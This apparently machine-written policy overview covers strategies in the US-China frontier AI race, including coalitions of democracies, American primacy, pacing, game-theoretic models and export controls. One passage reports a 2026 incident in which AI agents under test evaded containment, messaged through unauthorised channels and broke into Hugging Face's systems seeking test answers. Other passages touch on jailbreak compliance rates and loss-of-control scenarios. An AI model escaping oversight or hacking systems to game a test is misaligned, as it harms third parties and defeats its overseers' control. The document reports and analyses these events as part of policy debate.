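# Strategies for the frontier AI race: coalitions, national primacy and coordination among states and firms

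## The AI race and the terms used to describe it

The AI race is the competition among companies, and the governments behind them, to build the most capable AI systems and gain wealth and power from them. Researchers and officials use the term "frontier AI" for the most capable current systems and the firms that build them. Nearly all of those firms are American or Chinese. Some people want the world's democracies to build a lead together and use it as leverage in negotiations. Others want the United States to win outright, and still others want Washington and Beijing to agree on limits. Some also propose that smaller countries build AI together, or that the companies coordinate among themselves.

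### Who is competing, and with what

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are the leading American developers. Their main Chinese rivals are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and the internet group Alibaba, while Huawei supplies many of the Chinese chips. In late November 2026, the highest-scoring public model on one composite index was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, with 65 points, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, though the index's method had just changed in a way that slightly disadvantaged Chinese models.

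Companies train the leading models in both the United States and China. The US government intervenes mainly through export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad. The Chinese government writes national plans and provides capital.

The scarcest input is compute, meaning the specialised chips that train and run AI models and the processing those chips do. Firms with more money can buy more of it. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony given in April to a committee of the US House of Representatives, compares Alibaba's plan to invest about $53 billion over three years with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026 alone. Export controls widen the gap by keeping the newest American chips from Chinese firms, except for those they smuggle in or use in overseas data centres. *Can the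 US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage in compute at about nine to one.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian thinks China's reputation for strength in the remaining inputs (talent, electricity and data) is exaggerated. She notes that of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power does not make up for missing chips. American and Chinese developers begin training on much the same internet data, and only about 1.1 per cent of web pages are in Chinese. Chan, by contrast, lists electricity first among the gaps in the American position, because China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. They disagree partly because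 Qian asks what could change the order of the leaders during a limited slowdown, while Chan asks what will sustain an industry for many years.

### Lead, pacing and related terms

A lead usually means the number of months a rival needs to match the best systems of the leading country or company. Most estimates put Chinese models some months behind American ones, but the length of a lead depends on what is measured. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks on which capabilities the leader is ahead, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model turns into military domination. Parrack distinguishes an American research lead of a few months from a compute lead of several years, and bases his argument on the compute lead.

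Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Its best-known advocate is Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the companies in the race. In the version set out in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), training and technical progress continue, but companies take the time to make their models safe and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. Parrack's version, which is easier to measure, would hold frontier research below its top speed, for instance by capping the compute that laboratories devote to it, while deployment continues as before. A moratorium, which goes further than either version, is an agreed halt to building AI beyond a stated level.

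The level in question is often superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. The Trump administration also uses the word, or the abbreviation SI, for AI in general. One path to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Amodei writes that this has begun across the industry, including at his own company, and that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. If he is right, a lead of a few months could soon mean a much larger difference in ability than it does now.

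A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) write of a decisive military advantage and set two conditions for it. Superintelligence would have to bring an extremely rapid leap in military capability, because rivals could match a gradual one or interfere in time. It would also have to defeat existing deterrents, above all the ability of a nuclear power to retaliate after an attack. Katzke and Futerman take these conditions from the advocates of racing so that they can test the advocates' conclusion, and do not themselves argue that the conditions will hold.

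A follower can shorten a lead without matching the leader's spending. One method is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic has accused several Chinese laboratories of distilling its models on a large scale. Chan takes the accusation seriously but thinks distillation explains only part of their progress, since they also publish real innovations. Followers can also learn from open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Anyone can then download, run and change the model. Many of the top Chinese models are open-weight, but most of the top American ones are not. Nobody can withdraw parameters once they are published, which complicates any scheme for limiting what AI may do.

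### Four contests under one name

"The AI race" has at least four meanings. In the narrowest sense, it is a race to be the first to build AI above some threshold, such as superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what a person can. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, had this kind of race in mind in November 2024 when it recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. It is doubtful whether China has entered such a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that only Washington appears to promote the story of a contest for superintelligence. Chan testified that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through the economy, although DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about AGI.

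Countries also compete over AI adoption. China's "AI Plus" programme promotes AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, and Chinese firms give away many of their models. According to figures cited in *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads in 2025 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and American models made up a smaller share.

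Market share is a separate matter, because a free download brings in no money directly. American firms charge for access to their best models and earn far more from them. But they have lost ground in China's market for AI chips, where Nvidia held at least 90 per cent before 2023 and Chinese suppliers had nearly 41 per cent by 2025. Someone who cares about market share may welcome a sale that looks reckless to someone who cares about a threshold. When President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could export its H200 processors to China for a 25 per cent fee, critics accused him of "selling out" national security (Babic and Wong, 2026, *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*).

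The last contest is military. The Pentagon's request for AI funds rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which has won Pentagon contracts, told a House subcommittee that the country that brings new technology into war-fighting fastest and most effectively wins. On that view, an army with the better model could still lose because of slow procurement or poor training.

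A race to a threshold ends when someone crosses it, while competition in adoption, trade and military power goes on indefinitely, and a sensible government would approach the two differently. If the first to cross the threshold gains a permanent, decisive advantage, second place is worth little. It then makes sense to spend heavily on speed, accept risks and deny the rival chips now, whatever the rival may build later. The rival also has reason to stop the leader before it reaches the threshold, by cyberattack or even a limited strike on data centres, as Katzke and Futerman point out. In a lasting contest, a country can make up a lost year, and long-term strengths such as electricity, universities, factories and allies matter more. Katzke and Futerman allow that if AI spread gradually, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, other states could probably keep rough military parity.

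The value of export controls depends on how long the race lasts. Chan finds that they slow Chinese laboratories in the near term but have spurred China to build its own chip industry, which may leave it stronger in the long run. They are therefore worthwhile for anyone who expects the race to end in two years, but may be a mistake if it lasts twenty. Pacing is better suited to a long race, since a few months' delay might decide a race to a threshold but would matter comparatively little in a contest that lasts for decades.

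### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, offers two simple models of whether rivals could hold back together, even if both wanted to. In both models, the United States and China choose separately whether to hold back or race. The numbers show how each country ranks the four outcomes, from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst, with the American number first.

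| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| US races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although both would have got 3 by holding back. Promising to hold back doesn't help, because each side gains by breaking the promise. An agreement lasts only if the penalty for cheating outweighs the gain from racing. Critics of a moratorium reason this way. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, as saying that a one-sided halt would give China an enormous advantage.

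| Assurance game (stag hunt) | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| US races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The assurance game is also called the stag hunt, after Rousseau's parable of hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. It differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in that each country prefers joint restraint to racing alone. Each country's best response is therefore to do what the other does. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, stable outcomes in which neither country gains by changing course on its own.

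Which outcome comes about depends on how confident each government is that the other will hold back. If the ranks are treated as amounts and *p* is the probability American officials assign to China holding back, restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to the United States and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is the better choice when *p* is above one half. If holding back alone would be a catastrophe, worth −5 instead of 1, *p* has to be above seven-eighths. Two governments that want the same outcome can still race out of fear, which is why people who favour this model put so much weight on verification, which means checking that the other party is keeping an agreement.

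Katzke and Futerman argue that the assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma, is the right model for superintelligence. They reason that a system able to overwhelm a great power's armed forces would also endanger the state that built it if that state lost control, so even winning alone is worth less than joint restraint. Babic and Wong arrive at the same game from milder premises, the gains from trade and the value of avoiding accidental escalation. Roussel and colleagues build a formal model in which either racing or restraint can be stable, depending largely on how bad the players believe a loss of control would be. The main question is whether a government prefers winning alone to holding back together. Leaders who are sure they could control a superintelligence may prefer to win alone, and the first table describes their preferences accurately.

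### From the 2017 plan to the calls for pacing

China published its New Generation AI Development Plan in 2017. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China, and issued further controls in 2023. Beijing responded by making self-sufficiency in semiconductors a priority.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, but the leading laboratories did not pause. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would use AI to achieve military superiority and negotiate from strength. A year later the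 Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it.

An incident in July 2026 gave new force to the idea of slowing down. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced their safeguards for the tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, exchanged messages through unauthorised channels, and broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained limited private data. They were looking for answers to the test. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis said that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things", Fortune (2026) reported. Hugging Face disclosed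 the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July. OpenAI had failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts from the company's technical report. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also examined the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

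OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and spoke of pacing capabilities when safety required it. In September Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access like that of employees. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt in July and that the damage was small, but he fears that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He bases this forecast on the recent speed of progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk joined the call for pacing. Trump opposed a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins".

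Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

### Five positions

The positions overlap, and some people hold more than one. Amodei wants companies to coordinate and governments to negotiate with China, but he also wants democracies to keep as large a lead as they can. Countries other than the United States and China have had the smallest part in the argument. Kumari warns that they may have to live within systems that others have shaped, while Babic and Wong think these countries could gain bargaining power by forming new alignments that combine, for example, Saudi Arabia's energy and India's engineers. The table gives each position in its simplest form.

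| Position | Who should lead | Who must agree | What its supporters fear most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition-first strategy (Amodei's entente) | The United States and allied democracies, together | The democracies first; China and other authoritarian states later, from a weaker position | An authoritarian state with the most powerful AI |
| American primacy | The United States | No foreign government | Loss of first place to China, including through limits that Americans impose on themselves |
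| Agreement between the United States and China | Neither country, beyond the agreed limits | Washington and Beijing | Loss of control over superintelligence, or a war that the race provokes |
| Middle powers building together | A group of countries outside the two powers, with AI systems of their own | The members of the group | Dependence on American or Chinese systems and on rules written elsewhere |
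| Coordination among companies | The present frontier companies, at a common pace | The companies, with legal permission from their governments | Commercial pressure to cut corners on safety |

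## The case for democracies building a shared lead before they negotiate

The coalition-first strategy has five steps. First, democracies secure the supply chain for advanced chips, which they mostly control already. Second, they refuse to sell those chips, or the machines that make them, to authoritarian rivals. Third, their companies use the extra compute to pull ahead. Fourth, the coalition shares the benefits with any country that accepts its terms. Finally, it negotiates with the governments still outside, which by then have less leverage.

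Amodei described all five in one passage of his October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. The coalition would seek "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" by securing its supply chain, scaling quickly and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use military superiority as a stick and a share in the benefits of powerful AI as a carrot, offering those benefits to more and more countries in return for their support. Amodei compared this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. Eventually, the remaining adversaries would do better to "give up competing with democracies" and take the benefits than to fight a stronger opponent. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union fell.

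The physicist Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, quoted the passage in *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024) to attack it. He noted that RAND, an American research organisation, also used the word "entente". In December 2024, *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, by Zelikow, Cuéllar, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Jason Matheny, who ran RAND, urged the United States to start "working very hard with allies to secure democratic advantage" in frontier AI. Cuéllar and Matheny also commented on drafts of a later essay in which Amodei laid out the coalition in detail, so these sources are not wholly independent.

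### The danger a lead is meant to prevent

Supporters of the strategy fear a dictatorship with much better AI than anyone else has. Amodei describes this danger most fully in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He defines "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought in January 2026 that it might be only one or two years away, or considerably further.

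Autocrats have always needed soldiers, police officers and informers, some of whom refuse to carry out the worst orders. Powerful AI could do those jobs instead. Amodei lists swarms of armed drones, surveillance that picks out the disloyal from billions of conversations, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and strategic advice from a "virtual Bismarck". A government could also use these tools against other countries, which would have almost no chance of defending themselves. Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party because China has the world's second-best AI, an autocratic government and an existing surveillance state.

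His main remedy is to withhold chips from China. He wrote that selling them is like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this line with approval in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, though he criticises much else in the essay it comes from. Anthropic had taken the same position with governments for a year. In December 2025, Chhabra (2025) testified for the company in the Senate that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

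In January Amodei still said that stopping AI or slowing it substantially was untenable, and that only a "slight moderation" was compatible with a realist view of geopolitics. He also said he was sceptical of most kinds of international cooperation on AI. He made an exception for biological weapons, because dictators do not want a massive bioterrorist attack either.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

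In May 2026, Anthropic published *2028*, a policy paper with two scenarios. The company aims for the one in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028. It estimated that the lead was then several months or more.

In that scenario, China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for abilities that American laboratories release in 2028, and democracies use the interval to write the rules. Other countries prefer to join the side with the better AI, so its market and coalition grow, and Washington gains leverage over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. In the other scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Chinese firms and government bodies adopt AI faster than their American counterparts, and data centres run by Huawei and Alibaba spread through poorer countries because they are cheap and good enough. Chinese military hackers get further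 into other countries' infrastructure.

The company divides the competition into four fronts: the capability of models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and resilience, meaning political stability through the economic upheaval. It considers capability the most important but concedes that China could win with slightly worse models if it adopted them faster and sold them more cheaply.

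Anthropic asks for three kinds of policy. The first would close gaps in export controls. American law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them, so Alibaba and ByteDance can reportedly train their best models on restricted chips in South-East Asia. The second would deter distillation, for instance through a law making clear that it is illegal. The third would have the government promote American AI abroad. Anthropic has a commercial interest in all three, since it sells the models that it accuses Chinese laboratories of copying.

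Anthropic expects such a lead to last because the advantage from compute compounds. A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and its models then help build their successors. But Anthropic also says that the competition has no finish line, so a lead "locked in" by 2028 would have to survive whatever chips China can make in the 2030s. The company has only a forecast of China's chipmaking, based on how little Beijing's heavy spending has achieved so far.

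It also argues that a comfortable lead would make AI safer. In a close race, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. Anthropic adds that Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In tests by a US government centre, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, against 8 per cent for American models. These figures are good evidence that Chinese models were easier to misuse, but they don't show that a longer lead over China would make American companies more careful, because those companies also compete with each other. Even in the favourable scenario there are several frontier laboratories, all American.

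### Membership of the coalition

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei described what coalition members would do. They would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would adopt compatible safety rules, so that a company could satisfy several regulators at once. They would spread the benefits of AI, for example by harmonising how they approve new medicines. They would use AI to defend one another and protect one another against threats from AI. They would have to renounce AI-powered repression and write safeguards against it into their own law. They would also coordinate economic policy in case AI destroyed jobs in many countries at the same time.

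Each state would keep full authority over its own affairs. The founders would be democracies with similar values, and other states could join as they met the standards, ideally until the whole world belonged. Staying out could put a state at a severe disadvantage if Amodei is right about the technology. He compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines.

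Access to chips and military protection would be a real inducement for a country with no frontier laboratory. The offer to Beijing is much less attractive. China would get no chips until it joined, and to join, the Communist Party would have to give up AI surveillance of its citizens, which is one of the ways it keeps power. Its leaders could easily take this as a demand that they stop governing as they do.

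### The three-step plan

By September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, Amodei wanted those leading the AI race to slow down. He proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside each company, coordinating among companies in democracies, and then coordinating with authoritarian governments. He still wanted a lead over China, but now partly so that democracies could slow down and still be ahead.

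Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling them. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are worth studying, and he believes that "even an extra year or two" of alignment work before AI becomes critically capable would greatly reduce the risk of disaster. (Alignment is the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend.)

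Amodei's position on chips did not change. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the measures he attached to the plan: restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, better protection against model theft, and action against unauthorised distillation. In November he described the third step as the United States seeking coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He welcomed the White House's incident hotline with Beijing. He was therefore asking much less of China than in 2024, when his plan required it to give up competing, but he was also offering less, because the deal no longer included a share in the benefits.

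Amodei says the steps need not happen strictly in order, and some who share his aim would start talks without waiting for a bigger lead. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, wants Washington to use its existing AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify them. A summary of its proposals, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, pairs this with extending the American lead to buy time and gain leverage in negotiations.

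### How much time a lead can buy

In the September essay, as Bauschard reports it, Amodei accepts that the democracies can slow AI development only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. A longer slowdown would put those projects ahead.

Suppose the follower starts 8 months behind, measured in months of work at normal speed, and stays at normal speed. If the leader drops to half speed, the gap shrinks by half a month every month and closes after 16 months. By then the leader has made 8 months' progress, so it is 8 months behind where it would otherwise have been. If the leader drops to three-quarters speed, it stays ahead for 32 months, but the total delay is again 8 months. If it stops completely, the follower catches up after 8 months.

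Even if progress is uneven, the leader can wait for as long as its lead lasts without falling behind. Suppose the leader could reach some dangerous capability in January and the follower will reach it in September. The leader can wait up to 8 months and still get there no later than the follower. If AI speeds up its own development, an 8-month lead may become a much larger gap in ability, but the leader can still wait only 8 months.

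This assumes that the follower's speed does not depend on what the leader does. Anthropic's own account of distillation and chip access suggests that it does. Let *L* be the lead in months, and *s* and *f* the speeds of the leader and the follower as fractions of normal speed. The follower catches up after *L*/(*f* − *s*) months. By then, the leader has delayed its own progress by (1 − *s*)*L*/(*f* − *s*) months. When *f* is 1, the delay is *L*. The table gives the results for an 8-month lead.

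| Follower's speed | Leader's speed | Months until the follower catches up | Leader's delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Half | 16 | 8 |
| Normal | Three-quarters | 32 | 8 |
| Normal | Zero | 8 | 8 |
| Seven-eighths, because there is less to copy | Half | 21.3 | 10.7 |
| Three-quarters, because controls hold it back | Half | 32 | 16 |
| One and a quarter, because of a crash programme | Half | 10.7 | 5.3 |

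The seven-eighths row is for a follower that gets a quarter of its speed from copying the leader. When the leader slows to half speed, that quarter also halves. If the coalition could stop the copying, the follower would fall to three-quarters speed and the leader would gain twice as much time as in the basic case. The leader could also run at three-quarters speed for as long as it liked without losing its lead. So someone who wants to slow down might also want tighter export controls. The last row shows the risk that a rival under pressure may speed up.

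Amodei wants a year or two for safety work, about as long as the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes to gain by 2028. A lead of several months is too short for that work unless controls slow China down or Beijing agrees to slow down too.

Slowing down also weakens a coalition's bargaining position, because it uses up the lead that gives the coalition leverage. If the coalition starts 8 months ahead and uses 6 of them to slow down, it enters the talks 2 months ahead. Parrack distinguishes a research lead of months from a compute lead of years, so democracies could give up much of the research lead and bargain with the compute lead. But compute gives the coalition leverage only if it is prepared to sell some of it or threaten to use it, and Amodei has ruled out selling.

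### Whether anyone could control what the coalition built

Tegmark rejects the strategy because he thinks developers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it. In an ordinary arms race, he writes, the winner ends up better off than the loser. He calls the AGI race a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either reaches the finish. He also thinks that if the West pursues an entente, China is virtually certain to do the same, and both will then cut corners on safety.

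His argument is partly technical. Developers mostly train models not to say harmful things, which is different from making them not want harmful things. He expected the first AGI to combine a language model with memory, databases and other software, and thought research on controlling such hybrids was very primitive. He challenged anyone with a plan for controlling them to publish it. He thought a company that claimed to have a secret plan would be lying, because a company with a real plan would have a strong reason to share it, in case a rival won the race and could not control its AGI.

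Tegmark's argument goes further than the stag hunt, in which a country should race if it expects its rival to. If he is right, a country gains nothing by racing even then, because an uncontrolled system would ruin both sides whoever built it. He therefore thinks self-interest is enough to make each government hold back. He proposes that countries instead pursue "tool AI", meaning systems that people can control and use for specific purposes. Each country would allow any tool that met its safety standards. AGI would have to wait until its makers could quantify the risk, as regulators already require for jet engines, whose failure rate is below 0.0001 per cent per hour. Once Washington and Beijing both had such standards, they could align them and press other countries to follow.

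Amodei agrees that AI could escape control but does not think the odds are fixed, and in November he rejected the picture of AI development as "a set of grim cosmic dice". He thinks the risk depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and test their models, and on whether they are willing to hold one back. Since many groups can build powerful AI, a careful one does more good by taking part than by abstaining. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But that is one company's promise, and its competitors could carry on.

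The Hugging Face incident supports Tegmark's doubts about control, and Amodei treats it as a warning to the whole industry. That is hard to reconcile with his statement, quoted by Bauschard, that Chinese projects will run alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". But Tegmark's line is hard to apply to the general-purpose models that companies now sell, which write software and do research largely on their own. A regulator who wanted to approve AI for drug discovery and forbid AGI might find that both came from the same model.

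A reader who replied to Tegmark thought the real disagreement was over whether loss of control or near-permanent authoritarian rule is more likely. Someone who fears lasting dictatorship more may accept the risk of building first. Neither side can reliably estimate these probabilities, yet both are asking governments to take large risks based on their estimates.

### How a rival might respond

China could act while democracies are still building a lead. Bauschard cites a March 2025 warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of the magazine *Foreign Policy*, that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the AI effort before the advantage became durable. He writes that an overwhelming American lead "could look like a closing window" to China. Taiwan is a particular weakness of the strategy because the coalition's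 advantage in compute depends on chips made there, within easy reach of the Chinese military.

Anthropic, by contrast, calls a neck-and-neck race destabilising and an overwhelming American advantage a powerful deterrent. But a lead deters only once it exists, and a rival is most tempted to strike in the years before that. Neither of Anthropic's scenarios includes a Chinese attempt to stop the United States by force.

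A less violent response would be to build faster. Phenomenal World (2025) raises the same concern as Chan, that chip controls have spurred China to do this. Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its main industrial programmes for chips years before the controls, and that clever algorithms have not made up for the shortage of compute. The dates show that China already wanted independence in chips, but they don't show how much harder it tried once the controls were in place.

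China may also refuse to negotiate. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China dismissed the September plan as a "Cold War playbook". The Global Times, a newspaper run by the Communist Party, accused Amodei of trying to preserve American hegemony and exclude China from AI governance. Falcucci argues in a letter to the Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, that Amodei can't expect China to negotiate after calling it a "grave danger". Falcucci would start instead from what both sides stand to lose, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which Amodei mentions. Mowshowitz, who supports export controls, also thinks such an adversarial tone is unlikely to produce good results.

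Amodei says his quarrel is with the Chinese Communist Party and not the Chinese people, but this distinction is unlikely to reassure the party. His better argument, which he makes about biological weapons, is that a government can want protection from a shared danger without liking or trusting its rival. If he is right, the two governments could discuss some risks now, whatever the size of the lead.

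### Whether the democracies would stay democratic and united

Amodei also takes seriously the danger that democracies will misuse AI. In his January list of who might use it to seize power, democracies with advanced AI come second, ahead of other autocracies and AI companies. Democratic governments normally face restraints on using their armies and intelligence services against their own people. But AI needs so few human operators that a government could get around those restraints, which are already eroding in some democracies. He compares armed democracies to an immune system, which people need but which can attack the body.

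Amodei therefore wants democracies to use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their adversaries. He would rule out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home entirely. In June he added a ban on using fully autonomous weapons inside the country, and proposed that courts and legislatures oversee such weapons wherever a government uses them. He would also stop officials from buying Americans' personal data in bulk, which current law allows.

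Mowshowitz doubts that rules like these address the underlying problem. Governments depend on their citizens as workers, soldiers and officials, and he thinks democracy has done well partly for that reason. If AI does that work, citizens lose much of their power over the state, in democracies as well as dictatorships. He also says that the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others is presumably the United States.

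The coalition would find it hard to discipline its strongest member. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan supply essential parts of the chip industry, which gives them some influence. But in Anthropic's favourable scenario, every frontier laboratory is in the United States, and its allies are mostly suppliers and customers. Amodei (2025) also named the United States first when he wrote in the Wall Street Journal of an advantage for "the U.S. and the free world". He says members must reject AI-powered repression, but he does not say who would judge whether Washington had complied, or what the others could do if it had not.

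Washington has not kept to the strategy's rule on chips either, since Trump decided to let Nvidia sell H200 processors in China. An ally that gives up its own sales there for a common policy has reason to resent that decision. Trump also opposes the slowdown that Amodei wants to use the lead for.

Even a united coalition might be the wrong body to handle some of the risks. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* points out that a biological weapon designed with AI, or an AI system out of control, would threaten both members and outsiders. A closed group would also struggle to secure verification and legitimacy. Amodei's answer is that membership could grow to include the whole world, with direct talks in the meantime. But while China stays outside, the coalition's inspectors would have no right to enter the Chinese laboratories that most worry its members.

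## The case for American primacy

Supporters of American primacy want the United States to build the most powerful AI first and stay ahead. They believe that AI will bring lasting military and economic power, and that China will pursue it whatever Washington does. They conclude that any limits Americans accept at home would help China win. They consider allies useful but don't think Washington needs their agreement before it acts.

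### Why supporters think the United States can't come second

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case in June 2024 in his 165-page essay *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he predicts that superintelligence would provide billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the result to the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and killed 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis, because its weapons were 20 or 30 years ahead of Iraq's. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. If AI improved itself very quickly, a few months might be enough.

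Unlike Iraq, though, China has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner replies that better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the political scientist James Fearon, who believes that nuclear powers could adopt countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Nobody can test either claim until a superintelligence exists.

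Aschenbrenner expected China to compete by building power plants and data centres faster than the United States and by stealing American algorithms, or even the trained models. He called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful" because a country could gain too much by cheating. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could reduce their arsenals safely because each kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few more would have gained either side little. If both had agreed to keep none, the first to build a few in secret would have dominated the other. Aschenbrenner thinks a limit on superintelligence would be as fragile as an agreement to keep no warheads.

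Like Anthropic, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead would make AI safer. American developers with a two-year lead could stop for six months at a dangerous point or move much of their compute to alignment research, but a two-month lead would leave them no time to spare. Under his plan, once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of AI, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the technology's spread. The plan is close to Amodei's entente and also includes democratic allies, but it puts the United States in command.

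The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) gave official support to the idea of a national project. According to MeriTalk, the first of its 32 recommendations called for a "Manhattan Project-like program". The program's goal was AI systems at least as good as people in every field of thought. The journalist who writes The Obsolete Newsletter called the evidence for the proposal "threadbare".

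### A government project or private competition

Supporters of primacy disagree about who should build the winning system. In the chapter *The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the government will take charge by 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories would agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge into a joint venture with cloud companies and the state. The venture might work with the Pentagon much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and electricity.

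He argues that companies can't protect their models from Chinese intelligence without help from American intelligence agencies. He also doubts that competing firms would delay a training run when the warning signs were ambiguous. Private companies would develop civilian products later, much as Boeing built bombers for the military and then used the technology in its 707 airliner.

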